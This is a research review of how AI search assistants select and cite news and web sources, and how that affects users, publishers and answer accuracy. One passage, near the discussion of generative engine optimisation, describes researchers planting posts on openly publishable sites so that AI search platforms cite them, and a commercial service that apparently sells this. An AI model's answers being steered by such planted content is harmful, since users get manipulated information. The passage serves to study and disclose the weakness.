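The models also searched for different kinds of information. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent, while GPT and Gemini hardly looked for polls and concentrated on positions. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations went to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. A voter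 was therefore more likely to learn how to vote and what the candidates say about themselves from GPT, and who was ahead from Claude.

Such differences between assistants spread attention across a whole population. In IPPR's data, the leading outlet on each tool received an average of 34 percent of that tool's news links. If people used the four tools equally, the BBC would receive only about 18 percent of all links, because Gemini and ChatGPT never cited it. No single company's ranking determines what everyone reads, and publishers that do badly on one assistant can make up some of the loss on another.

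People do not use the tools equally, however. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 34 percent of people across the countries surveyed used an AI tool every week and that ChatGPT was well ahead of the rest. The more one assistant dominates, the closer the range of outlets cited to the whole population comes to that assistant's range. Individuals gain even less from the differences between assistants. Almost all ChatGPT users also use Google, where an AI Overview may cite other outlets, but they benefit only if they put the same question to both.

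An audit of more than 150,000 answers about the 2026 midterms found that accuracy varied substantially between platforms (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). A voter's choice of assistant may therefore affect how accurate the answers are as well as which sources they cite, and the voter has no easy way to notice.

Yang found that models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI differed in which outlets they cited most, but all rarely cited right-leaning ones. Yang scored each outlet by who shared its articles, from −1 (mainly Democrats) to +1 (mainly Republicans), using more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts that researchers had matched to American voter records. Outlets above 0.33, which Yang classed as right-leaning, received 1.2 percent of the news citations from Perplexity's models, 0.8 percent from Google's and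 0.3 percent from OpenAI's. Ordinary news search may also return few right-leaning outlets. Using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the outlets themselves, Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's and Claude's selections were further to the right than those of Google News.

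## Why assistants cite the sources they do

Training can change only what the model itself does, and much of what determines an answer's sources happens elsewhere. Tannenbaum splits the chance that an AI search engine cites a page into two factors:

Chance of citation = chance that the page reaches the model × chance that the model then cites it

Crawler blocks, licences and the search index mostly affect which pages an assistant's search returns, while the model's preferences among sources mostly affect which of those pages it cites. Two assistants with identical preferences can cite entirely different websites if their search systems return different pages. Training can affect both the pages returned and the choice among them, because the model also writes the search queries.

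### Blocked crawlers

Publishers use robots.txt, a plain text file at a website's root address, to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. The file can't block a crawler that ignores it, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity have publicly committed to obeying it. Publishers can give separate instructions to crawlers with different jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text for training models, OAI-SearchBot builds a search index, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages on a user's behalf. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot can therefore still appear in ChatGPT's answers. Google offers less choice, since its Google-Extended setting covers both training and the use of pages in Gemini's answers.

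Zhou and colleagues used web archives to reconstruct the robots.txt files of their 8,082 media domains month by month. By December 2025, 2,613 domains had at some point blocked ChatGPT's search or user crawlers and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity's, compared with 484 for Claude and 271 for Grok. Depending on the platform, 85 to 97 percent of the domains that blocked crawlers had high or very high ratings for factual reporting, compared with 54.5 percent of the whole sample.

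The team measured the effect of a block with difference-in-differences, which here meant comparing the change in referrals to 2,309 sites that blocked Perplexity, at different times, with the change over the same period for 5,427 sites that never did. Before a block, Perplexity's referrals to the two groups moved in parallel, so the blockers weren't already falling behind. Afterwards, referrals to the blockers fell by 46 to 48 percent relative to the others. The uncertainty is wider than that range because the team used the logarithm of visits plus one, which can distort percentages for sites with few or no visits. Some publishers may also have put up a paywall at about the same time.

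The displaced visits seem to have gone mainly to other large outlets. For each site, Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of similar sites, weighted by traffic, had already blocked Perplexity. When that share rose by 10 percentage points among sites of the same size, the site's own referrals rose by about 52 percent. Referrals rose by 17 percent when the same increase occurred among sites with similar factual ratings, and by only 4 percent when it occurred among sites with similar politics. Almost all of the size effect came from the largest fifth of sites, and the smallest gained nothing.

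This second estimate is weaker than the first. Large sites blocked Perplexity most often. If their visits were growing faster than small sites' for another reason, the estimate would wrongly include that growth as an effect of the blocks. The effect vanished when the team randomly reassigned the sites' sizes and ratings, but that check can't rule out a separate trend among large sites.

Blocks also explain little of the overall concentration in Perplexity's referrals, because the pool of sites still open to it became only slightly more concentrated. Zhou and colleagues suggest the cause is Perplexity's own selection of sites or its users' demand.

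A block can still keep a single outlet out of an assistant's answers. The BBC was missing from ChatGPT's answers in IPPR's test, and OpenAI told City AM that it respects the choice of publishers like BBC News that don't allow their content in ChatGPT's responses. The BBC was also missing from Gemini's answers, yet IPPR found it in 52.5 percent of Google's AI Overviews. If the BBC has used Google-Extended, that would explain the difference, because AI Overviews draw on the index behind ordinary search, which few publishers can do without.

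Perplexity used the BBC in 36 percent of its answers, even though Tobitt reports that the BBC blocks its crawlers. It may have found the pages through another company's index. Similar indirect access could explain why blocking crawlers only halved referrals in the traffic data.

### Licensing deals

Rights holders and AI companies had signed about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). An early deal was between OpenAI and Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild and Die Welt. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would summarise selected articles from the publisher's titles, including paywalled ones, and link to them. Such a deal could raise a publisher's citations even if no rule favours partners, because the assistant can read more of its articles.

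In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with its API to look for signs of favouritism. They collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries over five weeks. According to The Decoder, Axel Springer's welt.de and bild.de made up about 13 percent of the references on the website and 2 percent in the API. Welt.de was the most cited source on the website and the 61st most cited in the API.

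These figures fit the suspicion that ChatGPT favours partners, but public broadcasters also had a much larger share on the website than through the API, 34.6 percent against 12.2 percent. The website seems to favour well-known news brands, while the API cites more encyclopedias and niche sites. Axel Springer's share was more than six times as high on the website, compared with nearly three times for the broadcasters, so its deal with OpenAI may also have raised its share. The two versions may also use different models or search settings, and OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. A better test would compare how a publisher's citations change after it signs a deal with how those of similar publishers without deals change over the same period.

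The same caution applies to the Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI. In IPPR's test, it was the most cited news source in both ChatGPT and Gemini, and that deal can't explain its lead in Gemini.

### The search index and the model's queries

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, come closest to separating retrieval from the other causes. Every day for 90 days, they sent questions about American home internet and business software to models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and collected 158,099 answers. They then repeated the questions in a way that revealed the searches each model wrote and the pages that came back. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned. The models' search results, even Gemini's, rarely matched Google's or Bing's for the same queries.

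The study compared pages only with others on the same website, so that a site's reputation couldn't distort the result. Retrieval explained 32 percent of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited those pages, and properties of the pages, such as length and structure, explained 2.8 percent. Part of retrieval's share is automatic, since ChatGPT can't cite a page that its search doesn't return. Because the figures compare pages within a website, they also don't explain why ChatGPT cites some websites more than others.

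The evidence conflicts on how much of the variation in citations lies between websites. Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, studied about two million citations and concluded that most of it does. Chen and Koudas put the share at only 13 percent. Their figure is more convincing because they also tested it on pages they had left out of the calculation, where knowing the website explained just 4 percent of the variation.

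A site can dominate even if neither the search system nor the model favours it. Reddit received 13 percent of Gemini's citations in the home internet data. It has discussions about almost every product, so it matches far more queries than a specialist site with one excellent page.

A model's training affects which sources it finds by shaping its search queries. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT adds the names of brands it knows to its searches. If someone asks for a reliable internet provider, ChatGPT might search for Verizon by name, which makes a small local company less likely to come up. This may be one reason 64 percent of ChatGPT's citations in the home internet data went to providers' own websites, compared with 17 percent of Gemini's. Moore and Dunne found a similar gap for business software, with 39 percent for ChatGPT and 14 percent for Gemini. If a model answers the question about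 the car ban by searching for Paris and Ghent because it knows those examples, it would miss what happened in a town the size of the resident's own.

### The model's own preferences

The cleanest test of whether a model favours a source keeps the text the same and changes only the name attached to it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 12 models, using articles from AllSides, a site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

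The models chose articles largely by the outlet named as the source. Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when the articles under those names were written from a right-leaning perspective. Right-leaning outlets may therefore be nearly absent from the citations Yang counted partly because of their names, and not only because of what they publish. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

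Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on real web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. All 12 models favoured some websites over others when the results met the user's requirements equally well. The team then looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. Models typically chose the worse result 68 percent of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, and 2 percent of the time when the sites were reversed.

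A list of requirements can't capture everything that makes one hotel better than another, so those percentages may overstate the effect of the name. In a stricter test, the team swapped the website names between two results and left the text unchanged. Depending on the model, a favoured name made a product 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and an academic paper 9 to 21 points more likely. The effect was smaller for hotels, where for a few models it could have been chance.

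Some of these preferences are sensible. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, models chose health papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time, but computer vision papers with that label only 19 percent of the time. Song and colleagues noticed that models used a shop's name to guess a price that the search result left out. When they added the same price to both products, the preference for the favoured shop shrank by 3 to 28 points. A source's reputation is useful evidence when a model can't check a claim directly, but it can also make the model overlook a better page.

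A model can be influenced more by how often a claim is repeated than by how credible its source is. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims from invented sources. The models favored claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this. An assistant might therefore favor a mistaken claim that many websites have copied over a correct one that appears once. The team also developed a method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent while keeping most of the models' original preferences between sources.

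Other researchers have asked models to rate the credibility of news outlets. According to Zhou and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yang and Menczer found that the models largely agreed and had a liberal slant. But such ratings don't reliably predict what a model will cite. Khan and colleagues found that a model's stated ranking of sources often differed from the ranking implied by its choices.

Researchers don't know exactly where the preferences come from, but how often an outlet's name appears in training data seems to explain little. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large training datasets. Fox News appeared often but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. The counts may predict so little because they don't record whether the text praised or criticised the outlet.

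The effect of fame is clearer for products. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o web snippets and asked it to rank brands. On average, 16 percent of the brands it ranked appeared in none of the snippets. GPT-4o is an old model, but Chen and Koudas found that 46 percent of the brand mentions in newer ChatGPT answers also had no supporting page. A model can therefore cite a wide range of websites and still recommend companies it learned about in training.

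### What gets a page cited

Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 pages each from AI search and ordinary search. The AI search pages were easier to read and had slightly more structured code. The team also trained a classifier to distinguish domains that only AI search returned from those that only ordinary search returned. The most useful features were a domain's popularity and its number of outgoing links. AI search returned less popular domains.

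The classifier wasn't very good, however. When it assigned a domain to AI search, it was right about two thirds of the time. About 60 percent of the domains that only one kind of search returned came from AI search, so if the test data had the same mix, guessing "AI search" every time would have been right nearly as often.

Differences between websites also don't show whether changing a page would get it cited more. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18 percent more citations than pages without one. But the block made no clear difference among pages on the same website; the sites that ChatGPT and competing assistants cite most use such blocks more often. The same was true of summary boxes, author names and the hidden labels that describe a page to machines. Moore and Dunne, who run an optimisation firm, found that most of their industry's standard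 advice had little or no effect when they compared pages on the same site.

Both studies found that pages get more citations when their text closely matches the questions people ask. In Chen and Koudas's data, pages whose best paragraph matched moderately better (by one standard deviation) got 15.5 percent more citations. Pages with more links from other websites got many more citations from Gemini but hardly any more from ChatGPT. The old worry that links make popular pages more popular may therefore apply more to some assistants than to others. But the researchers counted the links after the citations, so the citations may have come first.

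Marketers call the effort to get cited by AI assistants "generative engine optimisation", or GEO. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an early experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, adding quotations, statistics and references to a page raised its visibility in AI answers by up to 40 percent. Chen and Koudas point out that such tests skip retrieval by giving the model a fixed set of pages. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead advise companies to seek coverage in independent media, because AI search cited these far more than companies' own pages or social media. If every company follows that advice, the publications that assistants already cite will have even more material for assistants to cite.

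A cheaper way to get cited is to post on a site that assistants already cite. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that ten AI search platforms kept returning to the same domains, many of which let anyone with an ordinary account publish. Posts that the researchers placed on such sites appeared in citations and answers. The researchers also bought one commercial service that appeared to work this way, though a single purchase can't show how common the practice is. Source concentration makes this manipulation easier because there are fewer sites to target. Counting domains wouldn't reveal it, because the planted posts are on the same domains as honest ones.

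### What training could change

Training can both create and remove preferences among sources. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products labeled with the names of invented shops, rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the user's request. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80 percent of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time between equally good products. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models developed no preference. The same balanced training also reduced an existing preference for Amazon, which the models had chosen 54 to 63 percent of the time and afterward chose about 50 percent of the time.

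A developer who rewards only good answers can therefore unintentionally train a model to favour certain websites. The experiment covered small models choosing between two products, so it is weak evidence about how a large assistant would treat newspapers. Training could also change a model's search queries, for example by teaching it to search for a type of company or town before it searches for names it remembers.

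Other causes have to be addressed outside the model. If the search never returns a page, developers would have to change the index, the ranking or the number of results to include it. They could also remove near-identical copies before the model reads them, which would limit the effect of repetition. Hiding website names while the model selects passages would weaken its preference for particular sites without any training, but it would also remove a useful clue about which pages are reliable.

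Blocks and licences depend on agreements or law, so training a model differently can't undo a refusal like the BBC's. If a licence promised a publisher prominent placement, the developer could breach the contract by training its model to treat sources evenly. Outsiders can't tell whether any deal includes such a promise unless the companies disclose the terms.

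## What narrow sourcing does to users and publishers

A resident who asks about a local car ban could get a one-sided view from an answer that draws on too few sources. The local newspaper that reported on the ban could lose the visits that pay for its reporters. Researchers have run experiments on users and measured traffic to publishers, but most of this work concerns AI answers in general, not the range of sources behind them.

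### What people look for and believe

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran an early experiment on whether chatbots narrow what people look for. They randomly assigned 115 Americans to use ordinary search, a chatbot with references or a chatbot without them. Each participant researched a controversial question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. All three tools searched the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

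With ordinary search, the share of queries that leaned towards the participant's existing view was 1.5 percentage points higher than the share that leaned against it. The gap was 15 points with a chatbot that gave no references and 16 with one that did. Participants made only about three and a half queries each, so the chatbot gap amounts to roughly one extra one-sided query for every two people. Their opinions did not measurably change, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But when participants then read one new article that agreed with them and one that didn't, chatbot users agreed with the first more than the second by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for people who had used ordinary search.

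Narrow sourcing can't explain these differences, because every group searched the same balanced documents. People may put more of their opinion into a question when they talk to a chatbot. A resident who asks "why would a car ban ruin the shops?" will get different pages from one who types "car ban effect shops", however many websites the index contains. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot slanted towards the user's view made queries even more one-sided. Sharma and colleagues changed both the chatbot's documents and its instructions, so the effect of the documents alone is unknown.

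Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A shift of that size would give a typical reader of the benefits summary a more favourable attitude than about 60 percent of the people who saw no summary. The harms summary also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but the benefits summary had no clear effect on either. Because the summaries were one-sided by design, the experiment shows that a one-sided answer can persuade people, but not how often narrow sourcing produces one.

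*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* describes an experiment at The Washington Post which found that AI answers can broaden what people encounter. The experiment covered 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's own search in October and November 2024. All of them got the usual results, and a random group also got an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The effective number of topics per reader was 5.55 with AI answers and 4.58 without. The ten most popular topics made up 37 percent of what the average reader saw with AI answers and 41 percent without.

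This result depends on counting an answer as read once it appears on the screen, and on inferring its topics from the articles it cites. When the researchers counted only the articles that people opened, they found no clear difference in how widely each person read. All the articles also came from one newspaper, so people saw more topics but no more publishers.

None of these experiments separates the effect of source diversity from the effect of reading a single written answer. A proper test would give people answers of the same length and style, with the same number of links, based on either a narrow or a wide range of sources, and then compare what people know and believe. A separate test could keep the sources the same and vary the number of viewpoints. Until someone runs such tests, the claim that narrow sourcing itself narrows people's views is plausible but unproven.

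### Trust in citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) comes closest to varying the number of sources. Participants trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not clearly increase trust further. A company that cut its links from five to one might therefore see no fall in user ratings, which supports Yang's doubt that users will correct narrow sourcing.

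Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether links must be right to raise trust. They showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, taxes and vaccines. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant effect. For seven of the questions, they also tested versions in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.021 points lower with the bad links, a difference that could have been chance. People shown references spent about six seconds longer on each question, but Li and Aral found no evidence that they noticed the bad links.

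In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, however, random citations did lower trust. Random citations may be easier to spot than a single bad link in an otherwise sound list. Neither experiment suggests that readers would reward an assistant for citing a wider range of sources.

Marking uncertainty affected trust more than adding links did. When Li and Aral coloured parts of an answer by the model's confidence, trust fell by 0.157 points. The confidence marking that Aral and colleagues propose might therefore do more than a longer list of sources to make readers cautious, though it could also make them distrust correct answers.

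### How often people click through

Readers have to open a source to check it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which uses data from the Pew Research Center, reports that people clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They very rarely clicked the sources cited in the overview.

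These figures don't show that overviews halve clicks, because Google doesn't show overviews at random. In the 2025 data collected by Aral and colleagues, 60 percent of queries phrased as questions got an overview, compared with 12 percent of queries meant to reach a particular website. Someone who types a website's name will probably click with or without an overview, which raises the click rate for results pages without one. The Pew researchers, who make no causal claim, also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April 2025, not at the moment of each search, so they may have misclassified some visits.

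In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026, they paid Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up, while another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95 percent of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

| Searches for which Google produced an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
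|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38 percent on the searches where they appeared. On other searches, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the overviews caused the difference. The extension sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, where people clicked even less, but so many people in this group dropped out or bypassed the extension that this result is only suggestive.

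People who saw the overviews clicked less, but they reported finding information as easily, and rated the results as highly, as people whose overviews were hidden. Agarwal and Sen measured satisfaction, not whether people ended up with correct or balanced information.

People also read few sources before AI search, which is a strong reply to the worry about users. Even with the overviews hidden, more than half of these searches ended without a visit to an outside website. An overview with nine links can combine more pages than most people would have opened. Among Washington Post readers who received AI answers and opened articles, the effective number of topics was 3.81 for the articles alone and 5.48 with the answers included.

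The reply works better for factual questions than for contested ones. An answer can cite nine pages and take nearly everything from two of them. It can also merge the motorists' club's arguments with everyone else's, so readers can't tell whose opinions they are reading.

### Whether visits become more concentrated

Publishers as a group can lose visits without the remaining visits becoming more concentrated. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, clicks on the first result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search when an overview appeared above the ordinary results. Results further down lost fewer clicks, partly because they had fewer to lose. Since ordinary search tends to put well-known sites first, those sites may account for much of the total loss, though small sites are less able to withstand their share.

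*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,394 Americans who became regular chatbot users between August 2023 and January 2024. They began visiting more different websites each week when they adopted a chatbot, and the increase lasted several weeks. But people may start using a chatbot when they have a big task, such as planning a move, which would take them to more websites anyway. The data also predate ChatGPT's search product, so they show little about the effect of its citations.

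Gholami and colleagues used newer data from 308 Chrome users to compare chatbots with search engines directly. They recorded the outside websites people visited in the five minutes after each query and calculated an HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.639 after chatbot queries and 0.644 after the same people's search queries. Over whole browsing sessions, it was slightly higher for chatbots, at 0.634 compared with 0.630 for search engines. Gholami and colleagues conclude that chatbots spread people across more websites. But the differences are small and reported without margins of error, so they support only the weaker claim that chatbots don't concentrate visits more than search engines do.

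Even that claim is about individuals. If everyone went from a chatbot to the same two websites and divided their visits equally, each person's HHI would be 0.5, lower than any of these averages, even though two websites would have all the traffic. The study also counted any website opened within five minutes, whether or not the chatbot had linked to it. The main text refers to individual domains but a note to the results refers to categories of website, so it isn't entirely clear which the index measures. These figures therefore don't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who pooled everyone's visits and found that referrals to media sites were more concentrated from AI platforms than from search.

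### The feedback argument

Aral and colleagues base much of their case for quotas on a feedback loop in which publishers lose visits and report less, leaving assistants with fewer sources. A local newspaper that lost advertising income this way might lay off the reporter who covers council meetings, and an assistant could then cite only the council's page and a short agency story on the car ban. If small newspapers close first, the remaining citations go to fewer and larger publishers.

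Each step is plausible, but researchers have measured only the first one well:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI answers reduce visits to websites | Randomised experiment on AI Overviews |
| Fewer visits reduce publishers' income | Likely for sites funded by advertising, but none of these studies measured it |
| Lower income leads to less original reporting | Not measured in these studies |
| Less reporting leaves assistants with fewer sources | Not measured in these studies |
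| Small publishers suffer most | Argument based on their finances and bargaining power |

Google produced an overview for about 42 percent of the searches Agarwal and Sen observed, so a 38 percent loss of clicks on those searches is a loss of roughly 15 percent across all searches. That loss is serious and would grow if Google showed overviews more often, but it is smaller than some figures in the public debate. Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026) reports that a group of news outlets told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by 89 percent. Publishers also expect their search traffic to fall by 43 percent within three years. The 89 percent figure comes from companies asking the regulator to act, and the 43 percent figure is a forecast.

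The effect on income depends on how a publisher earns its money. Interface expects outlets funded by advertising to suffer most, because they need page views, while subscriptions and public funding offer some protection in the short term. But subscription newspapers also need visitors to turn into subscribers. In a later summary of their experiment, Agarwal and Sen write that licence fees may replace some advertising income but not these relationships with readers. They also found that visitors who clicked despite an overview stayed no longer on the websites they reached, which seems to contradict Google's claim that overviews send publishers better visitors.

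The closest evidence on supply comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Gholami and colleagues cite studies that found that activity there declined after ChatGPT's release, so a chatbot can apparently shrink a source of the kind it learns from. But this is weak evidence about newspapers, because volunteers write Stack Overflow's answers. Activity probably declined because programmers took their questions to ChatGPT, not because the website could no longer pay its writers.

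Source concentration also plays only a limited part in the feedback argument. If people stop clicking, publishers lose visits however evenly an assistant spreads its citations. Agarwal and Sen found that citations in AI Overviews produced only about 8 percent of all clicks. Suppose the local newspaper used to get 1,000 visits a month from searches that now show an overview. It would keep about 600, and roughly 50 of those would come through citations if its share were typical. A diversity quota that doubled the citation visits would recover only about 50 of the 400 lost visits.

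A quota could make a bigger difference in ChatGPT, which shows no list of ordinary search results beside the answer. But Shi and colleagues found that few ChatGPT sessions lead to an outside website, so a publisher would still gain little unless more people clicked.

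## Whether more diverse sources make answers less accurate

A diversity quota that brings publishers few extra visits is hard to defend if it also makes answers less accurate. Its effect on accuracy depends on how reliable the added sources are, whether they gathered their information independently, and how the model combines them.

Suppose an assistant has to work out whether shop takings fell in a town that closed its centre to cars. Three newspapers have reported on it, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right. If they investigated separately, all three are right 51.2 percent of the time and exactly two are right 38.4 percent of the time, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If two of them copied the third, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as one newspaper alone.

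Extra sources can also make answers less accurate. Suppose one source is right 90 percent of the time and two others only 60 percent. If all three get an equal vote, the majority is right 79.2 percent of the time, which is worse than using the best source alone. The loss comes from weighting the sources equally. An assistant that knew how reliable each source was could weight them by their odds of being right, which are 9 to 1 for the best source and 1.5 to 1 for each of the others. The two weaker sources together reach only 2.25 to 1, so they could never outweigh the best one. That would take six such sources, all independent and in agreement.

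Language models don't weigh sources this neatly. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, repeating a claim could make a model stop following the more credible source. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, cite another study in which reworded copies of one document changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of different documents.

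Ross and colleagues tested questions on which all the sources agree. They asked four small models 1,900 questions about invented events, which the models could not answer from their training, and supplied up to five documents with each question. Every document contained enough information to answer it. The documents were copies of one text, paraphrases of it, or texts of five kinds: a news article, a social media post, a corporate document, an encyclopedia entry and a blog post. The last row of the table comes from a partly different set of questions.

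| Documents the model read | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies of it | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| Five documents of different kinds | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |
| One encyclopedia entry | 70.1% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 82.4% |

Giving models different kinds of document raised the share of correct answers by 11 to 24 percentage points, while copies and paraphrases barely changed it. A model that misreads a social media post gets another chance with a clearer text. None of the documents was mistaken, so the gain didn't come from accurate sources outvoting inaccurate ones. Ross and colleagues attribute it to the variety itself, and it persisted in a smaller test that excluded documents containing the answer's exact or nearly exact wording.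 But a single encyclopedia entry did almost as well as all five documents for three of the models, and slightly better for the fourth. Choosing the clearest page might therefore provide most of the benefit with one source.

### How a reranker adds variety

The experiment also guaranteed that every added document was useful. A real search system has to find variety among pages that may not contain the answer. The best-known method is maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, which common developer toolkits offer as an optional setting. It picks the page closest to the question, then repeatedly adds the page with the highest score:

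Score of a page = λ · (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) · (highest similarity to any page already picked)

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1, the method ranks by relevance alone, and lower values penalise repetition more. Suppose the system has already picked a page on shop takings and has three candidates for second place. One is a near-copy of that page, with a similarity of 0.89 to the question and 0.95 to the first page. Another covers access for disabled people (0.70 and 0.30), and the third is a soup recipe (0.25 and 0.05).

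| λ | Near-copy | Disabled access | Soup recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **0.71** | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | **0.40** | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.00 | **0.04** |

At a setting of 0.9, the system wastes its second place on the copy, and at 0.3 it picks the soup page. The right setting depends on which pages are available, so a value that works for one question can fail for another.

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a set of pages as a whole. It represents each page as an arrow whose length is the page's relevance and whose direction is its meaning. The score depends on how much space the arrows span, and two arrows that point almost the same way span very little. Together, two pages with a similarity of 0.95 score about a ninth as high as two equally relevant pages with a similarity of 0.3. Checking every possible set would take too long, so systems usually add pages one at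 a time.

Both methods compare only the text of the pages, so they would count two articles from one newspaper as diverse if the articles covered different things, and two independent investigations as repetitive if they reached the same conclusion in similar words.

### When diversifying helps

Brouillette and colleagues tested these methods on 7,405 questions that each need two Wikipedia articles. For each question, every method picked five passages from the same pool of about 100. When the pool had few duplicates, picking the five passages closest to the question found 78.7 percent of the needed articles. MMR and a DPP picked passages that were more spread out by every distance measure, but they found fewer of the needed articles. MMR found 78.0 percent at its mildest setting (0.9) and 48.1 percent at its strongest (0.3), and the DPP found 69.1 percent.

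Better tuning could not have helped these methods much. The team calculated the results of choosing the best method and setting for each question separately, with the correct answers known. Even this did better than using the closest matches for only 5.8 percent of the questions.

The team then added near-copies to the pools by shuffling the sentences of existing passages, and kept the pools the same size. This test is deliberately harsh because half the copies came from the needed articles, and copies of one needed article can crowd out the other. The table compares the pools with the fewest and the most copies. The answers come from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model released in August 2026.

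| Method | Needed articles found, few copies | Needed articles found, many copies | Exactly correct answers, few copies | Exactly correct answers, many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest matches | 78.7% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 41.7% |
| MMR at 0.7 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| Diversify only when needed | 78.7% | 74.3% | 50.8% | 47.8% |

MMR lowered the share of correct answers by about three percentage points when there was little repetition and raised it by six when there was a lot. On a second set of questions that need several articles, the corresponding changes were a drop of four points and a rise of six.

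Diversifying started to help when between 0.12 and 0.30 percent of all pairs of passages were near-copies, which is between 6 and 15 pairs in a pool of 100 passages. Six newspapers that print the same agency report would form 15 pairs, so searches for news could easily reach this level. The threshold varied with the questions and the software. When a single document was usually enough, as with one set of scientific claims, diversifying made no clear difference however many copies the team added.

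Many systems cut pages into overlapping passages, which also creates repetition, but the effects here were smaller. With heavy overlap, selecting the closest matches found 75.0 percent of the needed articles on the main set of questions, and MMR found 76.6 percent.

The last row of the table shows the team's rule, which diversifies only when the closest matches contain too few distinct documents for the question. The rule counts them with the Vendi score, a version of the effective number of sources that takes similarity into account. Five identical passages count as one document, two passages with a similarity of 0.95 count as 1.12, and five unrelated passages count as five. The rule switched MMR on for under 1 percent of questions in the cleanest pools and 93 percent in the most repetitive ones, and its answers scored within 0.1 points of the better alternative in both.

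This helps explain why earlier studies seemed to favour diversifying. *Vendi-RAG* (Rezaei and Dieng, 2025) first searches with a strong preference for variety, writes an answer and has a second language model judge it. If the score is low, the system searches again and weights variety more heavily. Its accuracy was up to 4.2 percentage points higher than that of the best competing system. But the system also gets several attempts and a judge to choose among them, so the gain may not come from variety. Brouillette and colleagues also point out that repeated searches bring back overlapping material, which is when diversifying helps.

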